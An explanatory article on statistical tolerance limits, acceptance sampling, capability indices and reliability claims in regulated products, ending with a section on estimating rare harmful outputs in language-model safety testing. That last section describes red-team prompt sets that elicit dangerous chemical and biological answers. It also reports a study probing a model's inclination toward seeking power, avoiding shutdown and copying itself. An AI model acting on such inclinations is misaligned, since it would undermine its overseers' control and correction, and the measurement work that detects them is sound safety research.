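Switching rules give a buyer who receives many lots more protection than a single plan provides. The inspector moves from normal to *tightened* inspection when two out of five consecutive lots fail, and returns to normal after five consecutive lots pass. A supplier with a good record can move to *reduced* inspection. If a supplier stays on tightened inspection for too long, the buyer stops accepting lots until the supplier improves the process. The 1980 edition set this limit at ten consecutive lots, and the 2003 edition changed the rule.

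If a supplier's process runs steadily at 5% nonconforming, each lot has a 21% chance of passing the 35-unit plan, so the chance that at least two of the first five lots fail is about 99%. For a supplier at the AQL of 1%, the chance of at least two failures is about 3%. The rules therefore detect a bad supplier quickly even though the plan for each lot is lenient.

Tightened inspection for these joints keeps the sample at 35 and raises k to about 2.03. Acceptance then demonstrates 93.7% reliability with 95% confidence, so even the tightened plan falls short of 95/95.

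*Variables Sampling Plans* stresses that buyers have to follow the switching rules to get the full benefit of these standards. A design verification test usually consists of one sample, with no earlier or later lots, so the rules can't reduce the 21% chance of accepting a product with 5% nonconforming.

### Rejecting a lot with no bad units in the sample

A variables plan can reject a lot even if every unit in the sample meets the specification. *Variables Sampling Plans* gives the example of a device whose operating temperature must lie between 180 and 209 °F. The lot contains 40 devices and the AQL is 1%, so the inspector measures five. The readings are 197, 188, 184, 205 and 201 °F, all within the limits.

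The mean is 195 °F and the standard deviation is 8.8 °F. The estimated percentage nonconforming is 2.8%, so the inspector would accept this lot under normal inspection, which allows up to 3.33%, but reject it under tightened inspection, which allows up to 1.34%.

The decision is reasonable if temperatures are normally distributed, though suppliers may find it hard to accept. The limits are only 1.6 and 1.7 sample standard deviations from the mean. If the sample mean and standard deviation matched the lot's true values, about 10% of devices would lie outside the limits, and a sample of five could easily include none of them. The unbiased estimate is much lower than 10%. With five units, it reaches zero for a limit just 1.79 sample standard deviations from the mean, but an estimate of zero from so small a sample does not prove that the lot has no defective devices.

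The inspector can also accept a lot when a joint in the sample breaks below 11 N, because the rule uses only the sample mean and standard deviation. If the joints' true mean and standard deviation are 14.0 and 1.5 N, there is a 55% chance that at least one joint in a sample of 35 breaks below 11 N.

Rejecting the lot is a mistake if the supplier has already screened out the weak joints. Suppose a process makes joints with a mean strength of 13.0 N and a standard deviation of 1.5 N, and the supplier ships only those that have held 11 N. Every joint in the lot is good, but Q is typically about 1.8, so the 35-unit plan rejects the lot more often than not.

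### The normality assumption

All these plans assume independent, normally distributed measurements of a single characteristic. ASQ's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Variables for Percent Nonconforming* (2003) restricts Z1.9 to cases where "the normality of the measurements is assured" and warns users not to choose a variables plan merely because they have measurements. ISO also requires the production process to be under statistical control, meaning it varies only in a stable, random way.

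In routine production, the buyer can check these conditions because twenty lots of 35 measurements each provide 700 values, whereas a design verification test may have only its own 35 measurements.

### Using these plans for design verification

The reasons to use Z1.9 in design verification are mostly practical. Many manufacturers already have the standard in their procedures, their inspectors know how to apply it, and a reviewer can check the published operating characteristics without special software. The plans are also sound tests, provided the engineer chooses one by the buyer's risk instead of its AQL.

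Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973), a standard for the US Atomic Energy Commission, kept the MIL-STD-414 plans but changed how engineers selected them. The purchaser specified a *lot tolerance percent defective* (LTPD), the poorest quality acceptable in an individual lot, and the risk of accepting a lot that poor. The supplier had to find a plan whose operating characteristic curve passed through or below the point defined by the LTPD and that risk. The stated aim was to assure the quality of each lot rather than a long-term average.

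For a 95/95 claim, the LTPD and the risk are both 5%. The 35-unit Z1.9 plan for an AQL of 0.40% meets this requirement. Its k is about 2.18, just above the tolerance factor of 2.17, and a lot with 4.9% nonconforming has a 5% chance of acceptance. However, a lot with 1% nonconforming passes only about 70% of the time, compared with 94% under the original plan.

There are stronger reasons not to use the standard in the ordinary way. It makes the sample size depend on the lot size, which has little meaning for a new design. For a prototype build of 40 joints, the engineer would measure only five because the lot is small, even though the claim is about all the joints the company will ever make. ISO's standard is also expressly for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, so a single verification test is outside its scope. An engineer can now calculate the tolerance factor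 for any sample size in a spreadsheet, so the tables no longer save much work.

Some quality experts argue against lot inspection itself. If a process is stable, the lots differ only by chance, and the number of bad units in a sample is uncorrelated with the number in the rest of the lot. *Variables Sampling Plans* shows this with simulated lots of 200 from a process with 3% nonconforming. Sending back the lots with bad samples would not improve the quality of what the customer keeps. In 1980, Ford therefore required its suppliers to demonstrate stable, acceptable processes instead, and the Department of Defense adopted a similar policy in 1996.

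That argument does not count against measuring in design verification, where engineers sample to learn about the process rather than to sort good lots from bad. It does mean the report should describe the process, so "Accepted to Z1.9, AQL 1%" should become "35 joints measured, k = 1.89, which demonstrates 92.1% reliability with 95% confidence if strength is normally distributed".

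## Cpk and Ppk as reliability claims

Instead of a tolerance limit or a k-factor, a supplier's report may contain only a line such as "Cpk = 1.33". Cpk and Ppk are *process capability indices*, numbers that express how comfortably a process fits within its specification limits. Each is the distance from the mean to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. For the bonded joints, which average 14.0 N against a limit of 10 N, the index is

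4.0 / (3 × 1.5) = 0.89.

The index is the observed margin of 2.67 standard deviations divided by three, so it can support the same claims as a tolerance limit, but only if the reader also knows the sample size and which standard deviation was used.

### Within-subgroup and overall variation

Cpk uses the variation within *subgroups*, small sets of units made close together in time, such as five in a row. Ppk uses the standard deviation of all the measurements together. If the process is stable, the two are equal apart from sampling error. If the mean drifts between subgroups, only Ppk includes the drift, so Cpk describes what the process could achieve without it.

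Cpk and Ppk can differ greatly. When the 20 joints came from five batches, the standard deviation was 0.88 N within batches and 1.5 N overall. With batches as subgroups, Cpk is about 1.5 and Ppk is 0.89. On a normal curve, that Cpk corresponds to about three weak joints per million and that Ppk to 3,800. JMP's *Process Capability Overview* warns that within-subgroup indices require a stable spread, and that the mean and standard deviation are well defined only for a stable process.

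Sources use the label "Cpk" inconsistently. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* and SAS's *Standard Capability Indices* both estimate "Cpk" from the ordinary sample standard deviation, but other sources call that quantity Ppk. A reviewer who sees "Cpk" therefore has to ask how the supplier calculated it.

The related indices Cp and Pp divide the distance between the specification limits by six standard deviations and ignore where the mean lies. In NIST's example, the limits are 8 and 20, the mean is 16 and the standard deviation is 2. Cp is 1.0, but Cpk is 0.67 because the mean is only four units from the upper limit.

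### Converting a k-factor into an index

With one lower limit, a product passes a tolerance-limit test if (x̄ − L)/s ≥ k. Dividing both sides by 3 gives

(x̄ − L) / (3s) ≥ k/3,

and the left side is Ppk. A 95/95 test is therefore a requirement that Ppk be at least a third of the 95/95 k-factor.

| Units measured | Ppk needed for 95/95 | Ppk needed for 95/99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.33 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 1.17 |
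| 20 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| No limit | 0.55 | 0.78 |

With a Ppk of 0.89, the joints pass 95/95 and fail 95/99, as before. Cpk cannot replace Ppk in this test, because the k-factor assumes the overall standard deviation of a random sample. Ppk does not account for differences between batches. The joints from five batches pass at 0.89, although the limit that allows for batch variation was only 8.0 N.

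These thresholds look low to engineers used to capability targets. SAS reports the minimum values that the statistician Douglas Montgomery recommended for a single limit: 1.25 for an existing process, 1.45 for a new process or a critical characteristic such as strength, and 1.60 for a critical characteristic of a new process. If the measurements are normally distributed, an index of 1.60 corresponds to less than one failure per million, whereas a 95/95 claim allows up to 50,000 per million. A product can therefore legitimately pass 95/95 with an index that a production manager would reject.

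### The uncertainty in a reported index

A reported index is an estimate, and in small samples it tends to be higher than the true index. Kotz, Pearn and Johnson (1993), in *Some Process Capability Indices are More Reliable than One Might Think*, calculated that for a process with a true index of 1 and only one specification limit that matters, the sample index averages 1.09 with 10 units and 1.03 with 30.

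The usual allowance for sampling error is an approximation that A. F. Bissell published in 1990. For an observed index P from n units, the lower confidence bound is

P − z_C × √(1/(9n) + P²/(2(n − 1))).

The first term under the root comes from the error in the mean and the second from the error in the standard deviation. For an observed 1.33 from 30 units, the bound at 95% confidence is

1.33 − 1.645 × 0.185 = 1.03.

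Multiplying Cpk or Ppk by three gives the distance from the mean to the nearest specification limit in standard deviations, and the normal curve converts that distance to a reliability. With one limit, an index of 1.33 corresponds to 99.997% reliability, or 33 failures per million. The lower bound of 1.03 corresponds to 99.9%, or about 1,000 failures per million. The supplier can claim 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, but not 99.997%.

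The exact bound uses the noncentral t distribution. SAS uses the same calculation that gave the highest reliability the joint data support, then divides the resulting normal quantile by three. For the joints, the bound is 1.85/3 = 0.62, and Bissell's formula gives the same value to two decimals. The next table uses the exact method for an observed index of 1.33 and one specification limit.

| Units measured | 95% lower bound for the index | Reliability supported | Failures per million at that bound |
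|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 99.0% | 9,900 |
| 30 | 1.02 | 99.89% | 1,100 |
| 100 | 1.16 | 99.98% | 240 |
| No limit | 1.33 | 99.997% | 33 |

The same 1.33 can thus support anything from a 95/99 claim to a failure rate 300 times lower. NIST advises measuring at least 25 units before using the approximate limits, and generally at least 100 for a capability study. Quality Magazine attributes the move to higher index requirements partly to sampling error. By that reasoning, a supplier who observes 1.33 needs about 27 units to show a true index of 1.0.

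The "95% confidence interval" in software usually leaves 2.5% at each end. For an index of 1.33 estimated from 30 units, this gives a lower limit of 0.97, compared with 1.03 for a one-sided 95% limit. Comparing 0.97 with a 95/95 threshold errs on the safe side, but it is a stricter test than the plan requires. NIST's page uses a normal multiplier of 1.645 for indices with one specification limit and 1.96 for Cpk.

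With two limits, Cpk no longer determines the reliability. A process with a Cpk of 1 has 0.13% of its units outside the limits if only the nearer limit matters, and 0.27% if the mean is halfway between them.

### Indices in process validation

Medical device makers use capability indices to show that a manufacturing process works before they rely on it. The Global Harmonization Task Force, a group of device regulators and manufacturers, describes the procedure in its *Process Validation Guidance* (2004). The engineer first checks that the process is stable by measuring small samples over a period and plotting their averages and ranges on a *control chart*, which shows whether the process has changed. The engineer combines the data and calculates Cp and Cpk only if the process is stable. The values needed to pass depend on how severe a defect would be.

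The guidance illustrates this with a machine that heat-seals sterile pouches. Seal strength must lie between 2 and 4 kg, and the protocol asks for a Cpk above 1. After a week's production of each of two products, the charts are steady, Cpk is 1.75 and the company accepts the process. (The example's figures do not all fit together. An earlier stage reports a six-standard-deviation spread of 0.5 kg and a Cp of 1.8, but a 2 kg window divided by 0.5 kg is 4.)

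The protocol sets no confidence bound on the index. This doesn't matter for an observed index of 1.75, since about ten pouches would be enough to show that the true index is above 1. But an observed index of 1.05 would also pass, and a process with a true index of exactly 1 would pass about half the time.

Philips' *External Process Validation and Sampling Guideline*, written for the company's suppliers, includes the confidence level in the Ppk threshold. It offers plans with 15, 20 or 30 units and states that Ppk is the k-value divided by three. MedTech Intelligence describes the same conversion for device validation in general.

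| Units per run | Minimum Ppk for 95/95 | True Ppk that passes 95% of the time | Minimum Ppk for 95/99 | True Ppk that passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.42 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.28 |

The minimums are slightly stricter than the exact k/3. When there are two specification limits, Philips also sets a minimum Pp, for example 0.91 for the 15-unit 95/95 plan, because a wide, centred process can produce failures at both ends. The required reliability under normal production conditions ranges from 90% to 99%, depending on the severity of a failure. Philips specifies Ppk rather than Cpk because Ppk reflects all the variation during the run.

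Suppliers must complete at least three production runs, and each must pass on its own measured data, without pooling. A process with a true Ppk of 1.16 passes one 15-unit run 95% of the time but passes all three only 86% of the time. The rule stops a good run from compensating for a bad one, though three runs still provide little information about rare bad batches.

Philips requires an Anderson–Darling test before anyone calculates Ppk, and treats a p-value above 0.05 as showing that the data are normal, but 15 values are too few to show this. If the data fail the test, the supplier must look for a cause and may then fit another distribution or convert the measurements to pass/fail results, but may not test extra units. A 95/95 claim from pass/fail results requires 59 units, so a supplier who started with 15 cannot use that option. Philips also gives strength as an example of a naturally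 non-normal property, which is a reason for caution about the bonded joints.

### Criticism of the indices

Some quality specialists would abandon capability indices. The Pyzdek Institute's *It's Time to Ditch Process Capability Indices* cites Pignatiello and Ramberg's conference paper "Process capability indices: Just say no!" One complaint is sampling error. Quality Digest calculates that a Cpk of 1.15 from 30 units has a 95% margin of error of ±0.32. That interval is almost twice as wide as the gap between the Cpk of a process the article calls "bad" and that of one it calls "world class".

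A confidence bound on Cpk or Ppk accounts for sampling error, but not for non-normal tails. At a Cpk or Ppk of 1.33, the nearer specification limit is four standard deviations from the mean. A normal population has 33 units per million beyond that limit. A logistic population, whose tails are only somewhat heavier, has about 720, and an exponential population whose long tail is on that side has about 6,800. A normality test on 30 measurements would usually fail to detect that a logistic population isn't normal.

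Converting an index to parts per million is its weakest use, because the result comes from the normal curve and the data provide almost no evidence for or against it. A sample of 30 has about one chance in a thousand of including even one unit from a group that makes up 33 per million of the population. Checking that figure by counting would take about 90,000 units without a failure. A 95/95 claim needs the curve to hold only near its 5% point, where a moderate sample contains at least a few units.

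One of the two remedies NIST suggests for non-normal data is a Box–Cox transformation. Philips advises against it, arguing that transformed data do not represent the actual process. That argument is weak if the plan fixes the transformation in advance, but a small sample cannot show which transformation to use.

NIST's other remedy uses the median in place of the mean, and the distance between the 0.135th and 99.865th percentiles in place of six standard deviations. This avoids assuming a normal distribution, but those percentiles are too extreme to estimate directly from a small sample. A distribution-free 95% confidence limit for the 99.865th percentile requires 2,218 measurements.

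Instability is harder to correct for, because an index from an unstable process describes only the period sampled and gives no basis for predicting the next one. The carmakers' supplier standard QS-9000 nevertheless set a default Cpk of at least 1.33 for stable processes, and a Ppk of at least 1.67 for "chronically unstable" ones whose output met specification in a predictable pattern. The higher threshold provides extra margin, but no index can establish the future reliability of an unpredictable process.

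### The defence, and when an index is adequate

Defenders accept most of these points but blame how people use the indices. Porter (1990), in *Process Capability Measurement*, acknowledges that an index is only an estimate but prefers it to many other measures of a process or supplier. *Process capability indices*, an article on their "allure and perils", calls them a valuable summary and warns against relying on the point estimate alone. Even the Pyzdek Institute wants to keep the capability study because it shows whether the process is stable. It questions only the need to report an index afterwards.

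Kotz and colleagues offer a more technical defence. When the true mean is midway between two limits, an error in either direction brings the estimated mean closer to one of them, so the sample index varies less than Bissell's analysis implies. The reduction is small. For a centred process with a true index of 1 and a sample of 30 units, the exact standard deviation of the index is 0.138, compared with 0.145 from Bissell's formula. There is no reduction with only one specification limit.

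With one specification limit, then, a Ppk criterion is as good as the tolerance limit it is based on. It is adequate if the engineer has evidence that the process is stable, samples units that represent the variation in future production, and has reason beyond the sample to assume normality. The plan must also fix the sample size and derive the Ppk threshold from the k-factor. For the joints, it could read: "Measure 20 joints selected at random from production. Accept if Ppk, calculated from the overall standard deviation, is at least 0.80. This demonstrates 95% reliability with 95% confidence if strength is normally distributed."

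## Where product standards and regulators use tolerance limits

Some official documents set the confidence and reliability that manufacturers of regulated products must demonstrate, and the international standard for injection devices also supplies the k-factors. Under others, the manufacturer chooses both percentages but is expected to give a written reason for the sample size.

### Dose accuracy of injectors

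ISO 11608-1 is the standard for injection pens, autoinjectors and similar devices. Its fourth edition is ISO's *Needle-based injection systems for medical use* (2022). The current British text, BSI's *Needle-based injection systems for medical use* (2026), includes an amendment from this year.

The main quantity is the volume of each delivered dose. Its error limits are in millilitres for small doses and in percent for larger ones. If the limits were 0.01 mL and 5%, for example, they would be equal at a dose of 0.2 mL.

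The confidence is 95%, and ISO calls the reliability the "probability content", p. The manufacturer measures n doses and looks up k for that p and n in the standard's tables. The design passes if x̄ − k·s and x̄ + k·s both lie within the dose limits. ISO recommends sample sizes but accepts others if the manufacturer justifies them. These plans verify a design, and ISO does not intend them as criteria for releasing lots.

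The supplier NEST Scientific USA lists typical values from a 2021 Chinese standard, which predates ISO's revision. For dose accuracy at cool, normal and warm temperatures, p is 97.5%, n is 60 and k is 2.670. A success-run test for 97.5% would need 119 passes. The row for vibration testing also lists p as 97.5%, with an n of 20 and a k of 2.760, but that k is the factor for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. For 97.5% coverage, k would need to be about 3.2. A reviewer can catch such an error by recalculating k.

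Tolerance intervals save more test devices when a product has to pass under many conditions. In *Assessment of Flexible Dosing Volumes in an Existing Spring-Driven Autoinjector Platform*, Derakhshandeh, Eshraghi and colleagues (2026) tested whether three autoinjector models could deliver less than their intended volume. They measured 20 devices at each of 11 combinations of model and volume, 220 in all. For every combination, the tolerance interval covering 99% of devices with 95% confidence lay within the dose limits. Success-run tests would have needed 3,289 devices to support the same claims. However, the 95% confidence applies to each combination separately, and the 99% coverage depends on doses being normally distributed, which 20 devices could not establish.

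Selvaraj, Kulkarni and Pearce (2023), in *Open-source 3-D printable autoinjector*, used the wrong interval when testing their device against ISO 11608-1. They measured the share of each syringe's contents that the device expelled. For 1 mL syringes, they reported a 95% confidence interval of 98.28% to 99.58% and concluded that 95% of injections would fall inside it. But this is an interval for the mean, and only about half of their 15 readings lie within it. It also matches the interval calculated without the lowest reading, 85.5%. For 0.5 mL syringes, the reported interval of 99.51% to 99.54% contains none of the ten readings, which average 97.6%.

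Without an assumption about the distribution, the 15 readings for 1 mL syringes support the much weaker claim that, with 95% confidence, at least 82% of injections expel 85.5% or more.

The final draft of the amendment, ISO's *Needle-based injection systems for medical use* (2026), also limits the gauge's measurement variation to 20% of the distance between the specification limits, or 30% if the test destroys the unit. If a requirement has only one limit, the manufacturer has to choose a second endpoint, such as six standard deviations from the mean.

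For the bonded joints, that endpoint would be 23 N, giving a range of 13 N. If the gauge's variation is taken as two standard deviations on either side, the minimum the draft suggests, the 30% rule would permit a gauge error with a standard deviation of almost 1.0 N. An error that large would typically lower the 95/95 limit to 9.7 N, so a gauge that meets the rule could cause good joints to fail.

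### Emergency injectors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines an injector's reliability as the probability that it works as intended for a given time under specified conditions. According to the regulatory affairs society RAPS, the agency's draft guidance recommends 99.999% reliability with 95% confidence for emergency injectors, such as those for severe allergic reactions. The manufacturer Kindeva (2025) still cited this target.

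A success run for that claim takes 299,572 injectors. RAPS also reports that the agency treats the target as equivalent to one detected failure per 100,000 injection attempts after the product is on sale. One failure in 100,000 attempts matches the target failure rate, but it supports only 99.995% reliability with 95% confidence.

Manufacturers can split a reliability requirement into parts that can be measured. According to ONdrugDelivery's *Understanding Your Process Reliability*, the FDA usually accepts a tolerance interval for 99.99% of units, with 95% confidence, for each essential performance requirement. In the article's example, a needle must be between 17.0 and 20.0 mm long. With 30 needles, the two-sided k-factor is about 5.1, so a sample with a mean of 18.5 mm passes if its standard deviation is below about 0.3 mm. Pass/fail testing would require 29,956 needles with no failures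 to support the same claim.

A saving this large depends heavily on the assumption that the measurements are normally distributed. Limits that exclude 0.01% of a normal population would exclude about 0.17% of a logistic one, and 30 measurements would seldom be enough to distinguish the two. The separate claims also do not show that the device meets the system target, because a single characteristic that only just met 99.99% would allow ten times as many failures as 99.999% permits for the whole device.

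### Endovascular devices and packaging

For endovascular devices such as balloon catheters, which treat blood vessels from the inside, ASTM's *Standard Guide for Design Verification Device Size and Sample Size Selection* (2015, reapproved 2021) describes several statistical approaches rather than prescribing one plan. Manufacturers should choose the sample size before testing and be able to justify it.

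Engineers also have to decide which models to test. In ASTM's example, a catheter comes in 25 balloon sizes with two shaft designs. Larger balloons take longer to deflate, so the engineer can test only the largest balloon with each shaft. At 20 units per size, the engineer measures 40 catheters instead of 500. This works only if the engineer knows which size is worst, and ASTM warns that differences in manufacturing can make the true worst case differ from the theoretical one.

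ASTM defines the *safety factor*, one way to find the worst case, as the ratio of a device's performance to its requirement. For the joints, it is 14/10, or 1.4. It cannot replace the design margin because it doesn't account for spread. If the joints' standard deviation were 3 N instead of 1.5 N, the safety factor would still be 1.4, but about 9% of joints would fail.

For medical packaging, ASTM's *Standard Guide for Packaging Test Method Validation* (2017) addresses whether a test method can be trusted. It recommends analysing measurements as numerical values whenever possible, rather than converting them to pass/fail results, because pass/fail treatment loses information and may need more samples. The guide sets no universal sample size. For pass/fail methods, it refers manufacturers to their own confidence and reliability requirements or to an example chart.

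In one ASTM example, a team testing package seals switches from measurements to pass/fail data because the Ppk calculations usually fail even though seals are rarely out of specification. Seal strength must be 1.0 to 1.5 pounds per inch, and the tester reads to 0.01 pounds. ASTM attributes the failures to the tester's resolution, but this seems unlikely because rounding to 0.01 would raise the standard deviation of a centred process with a Ppk of 1 by less than 0.1%. A wide spread or a non-normal distribution is a more plausible cause, and the team should investigate it before switching.

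### Strength values for aircraft materials

Aircraft designers use tolerance limits as the strength values for their materials, before there is a product to test. An *A-basis* value is a strength that, with 95% confidence, at least 99% of the material exceeds. For a *B-basis* value, the proportion is 90%, with the same confidence.

US airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes require the 99% level where the failure of a single part would make a component lose its structural integrity. The 90% level is enough where other parts would safely take over the load. The rules require enough tests to establish the values statistically but do not specify how many.

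Treated as such a material, the 20 bonded joints would have a B-basis strength of 14.0 − 1.926 × 1.5 = 11.1 N and an A-basis strength of 14.0 − 3.295 × 1.5 = 9.1 N. With 100 joints and the same mean and standard deviation, the A-basis strength would rise to almost 10 N. More testing therefore lets the designer count on more strength and use less material. Without an assumption about the distribution, an A-basis value requires at least 299 specimens and a B-basis value at least 29. Differences between batches also lower A-basis and B-basis values, as they did for the composite material tested in five batches.

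### The inhaler dispute

An inhaler should deliver nearly the same dose every time, a property called *delivered-dose uniformity*. The FDA's 1998 draft guidance recommended a two-stage counting rule. The manufacturer measures doses from ten inhalers as percentages of the labeled dose. The batch passes if at most one dose is outside 80–120%, none is outside 75–125%, and the mean is within 85–115%. If two or three doses are outside 80–120% but none is outside 75–125%, the manufacturer tests 20 more inhalers, and at most three of the 30 doses may be outside 80–120%.

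This rule requires measuring every dose but discards most of the information, since 81% and 99% count the same. It also makes the same batch more likely to fail when the manufacturer tests more doses. If 1% of a batch's doses lie outside 75–125%, the chance of finding none of them is 90% with ten doses, 74% with 30 and 37% with 100.

IPAC-RS, a consortium of inhaler manufacturers, proposed a *parametric tolerance interval test* instead. "Parametric" means the test assumes a distribution, here the normal one. The batch passes if x̄ ± k·s lies within the dose limits, and k is smaller for larger samples.

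The FDA presented its own version to an advisory committee in October 2005. It limited the share of doses beyond each end of the range separately, whereas IPAC-RS wanted to limit the total share outside the range. The FDA's version required 95% confidence that at most 6.25% of doses were below 80% of the label dose and at most 6.25% were above 120%. The agency called this "87.5% coverage".

The choice between one total limit and two separate limits affects the test only modestly, and less than the coverage does. For a single sample of 30 doses, k is about 2.00 for a total of 12.5% and 2.08 for 6.25% at each end. If the sample mean is exactly on target, the largest passing standard deviation is 10.0% of the label dose with the total limit and 9.6% with separate limits. Raising the coverage to 95%, with 2.5% at each end, would reduce it to 7.7%.

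Sample size also matters, because 87.5% is the coverage the test demonstrates, not the coverage a batch needs to pass. The table applies the agency's limits to a single-stage test of a normally distributed batch with its mean on target.

| Doses measured | k | Share of doses that must be within 80–120% for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.74 | 99.98% |
| 30 | 2.08 | 99% |
| 100 | 1.80 | 96% |

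With 30 doses, a batch with 95% of its doses in range would pass only about one time in five. A manufacturer could reasonably call that strict, but the agency could reply that the manufacturer can measure more doses, an option the zero-tolerance rule had discouraged.

The FDA replaced the 1998 draft with a revised one in April 2018. Manufacturers should take their acceptance criteria from the agency's latest guidance, not the 2005 proposal.

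### What a reviewer needs to see

The justification for a sample size should cover both the 95/95 requirement and the chance that a good product passes. Choosing 30 units because the k table includes 30 addresses neither. A reviewer also needs evidence that the team chose the method and the limit before collecting data, because a team whose measured result fails could otherwise find a reason to switch to pass/fail counting.

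Evidence for the distribution should come mainly from earlier production. The plan also needs a fallback that the team can carry out, and a 15-unit plan that forbids extra units does not have one.

For the bonded joints, suppose records of 300 earlier joints from 30 batches fit a normal curve, confirm the mean of 14.0 N and standard deviation of 1.5 N, and show no differences between batches. The protocol could then read:

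> We will test whether, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of joints from this production process hold 10 N or more. We will select 30 joints at random from production and pull each until it breaks. If strength matches our records, this sample has about a 91% chance of passing. We will exclude a result only if the joint slips in the grips, and we will replace that joint and report the exclusion. We will examine every broken surface for a second type of failure and apply an Anderson–Darling test for normality at the 5% level. Our evidence for normality is the attached analysis of 300 earlier joints. If neither check finds a problem, we will accept the design if the tolerance limit, which is the sample mean minus 2.220 sample standard deviations, is at least 10 N. If the limit is lower, the design fails, and we will not test more joints. If either check finds a problem, we will not use the tolerance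 limit. We will instead pull 29 more randomly selected joints and accept the design only if all 59 hold 10 N.

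## Measured quantities and tail estimates in AI safety testing

Developers usually test a language model's safety by sending it a set of prompts, such as requests for dangerous instructions, and counting the harmful answers, as judged by a person or a second program. If a developer draws 59 prompts at random, asks each one once and gets no harmful answer, the result supports a 95/95 claim, meaning 95% confidence that at least 95% of answers to prompts of that kind are harmless. This claim is weak for a system that answers billions of prompts, and a much stronger one would require far more test prompts. Measurement could therefore save more tests here than it does for bonded joints, provided that the model has a suitable quantity to measure.

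A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. One candidate for a measured quantity is therefore the probability that a prompt produces a specified behaviour, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the prompt's *elicitation probability*, p. Two prompts that each produced a refusal when tried once may have elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in ten, just as two joints that both hold 10 N may break at 10.1 N and 18 N.

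A tester can obtain p in two ways. The model builds its answer from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in one answer gives the exact probability of that answer. This takes a single pass through the model, but it ignores every other wording of the same harmful content. The tester can also ask the same prompt many times and record the share of harmful answers. Repeated sampling covers all wordings, but it takes much more computation and only estimates p.

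### A tolerance limit for 100 prompts

Elicitation probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and are mostly close to 0, so they are far from normal. Jones and colleagues convert them to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which can take any value. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, 10% has −0.83 and 50% has 0.37. The score rises with p, so a limit on the score converts directly into a limit on p through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

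Suppose a developer draws 100 prompts at random, calculates p exactly for each, and finds that the scores have a mean of −2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A prompt with the mean score has a p of about 0.06%. High scores are the dangerous ones, so the developer needs an upper limit. The 95/95 k-factor for 100 units is 1.927, which gives

−2.0 + 1.927 × 0.4 = −1.23,

or a p of about 3%. If the scores are normal, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such prompts have an elicitation probability of 3.3% or less.

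Counting harmful answers would reveal little about these prompts. Their average p is about 0.44%, so running each of the 100 prompts once would produce no harmful answer about 64% of the time. A count also bounds only the average probability, which matters if users ask each prompt once, whereas the tolerance limit bounds the probability for individual prompts, which matters if someone can find a bad prompt and repeat it.

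For 99.9999% of prompts, the same formula raises the k-factor to about 5.41 and the limit on p to about 43%. The 43% figure depends entirely on the assumed tail, because a sample of 100 has only one chance in 10,000 of including any of the worst one-in-a-million prompts. The table shows how much the tail's shape matters, with the mean and standard deviation treated as known. The *Gumbel distribution*, which often describes the largest of many random values, has an upper tail that falls off exponentially.

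| Shape of the score distribution | p that 5% of prompts exceed | p that one prompt in a million exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.2% | 33% |
| Logistic | 2.1% | 70% |
| Gumbel | 3.0% | 89% |

### Forecasts from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues avoid assuming a shape for the whole distribution and model only its upper tail. They rely on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of values approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ, then falls along a straight line in the tail:

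log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set, estimating each score's S from its rank. Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(Their printed formula has −b instead of +b, which does not follow from the line before it.)

Suppose the ten highest scores among the 100 example prompts fall where they typically would in a sample from a normal distribution. The fitted line then predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a p above 35% and one in a million has a p above 67%. If the scores are normal, the correct figures are 19% and 33%. The line's estimates are too high because a normal tail falls off faster than an exponential one.

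To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 chemical and biological topics. They calculated the probability of one specified harmful answer to each prompt, using two Claude models and their base models. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They compared the tail fit with a "log-normal" baseline, which applies normal theory to the scores and calculates the expected highest score as if the sample mean and standard deviation were exact. The table gives average absolute errors in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of ten.

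| Forecast | Tail fit | Normal-theory baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the new prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| How often that forecast was too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold, from 100 prompts | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| The same share, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt is asked once, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

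An error of 1.7 means a forecast is off by a factor of about 50, so even the better method is imprecise. Its forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000.

The baseline was least accurate at estimating how many prompts cross a threshold, because a small error in a tail score corresponds to a large error in the share of prompts beyond it. In the example, one prompt in a million would exceed a given score under the normal curve, but about one in 800 would exceed it under the Gumbel distribution. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the baseline's error for the highest p by only 0.08, compared with 0.68 for the tail fit. This suggests that the baseline's error came mainly from assuming the wrong distribution shape, which a k-factor does not correct.

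Normal theory came closer to matching the tail fit in another experiment. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. For single questions, the average error was 0.06 powers of ten for the tail fit and 0.12 for the baseline. For scores that combined ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the baseline's estimates were still too low about 80% of the time.

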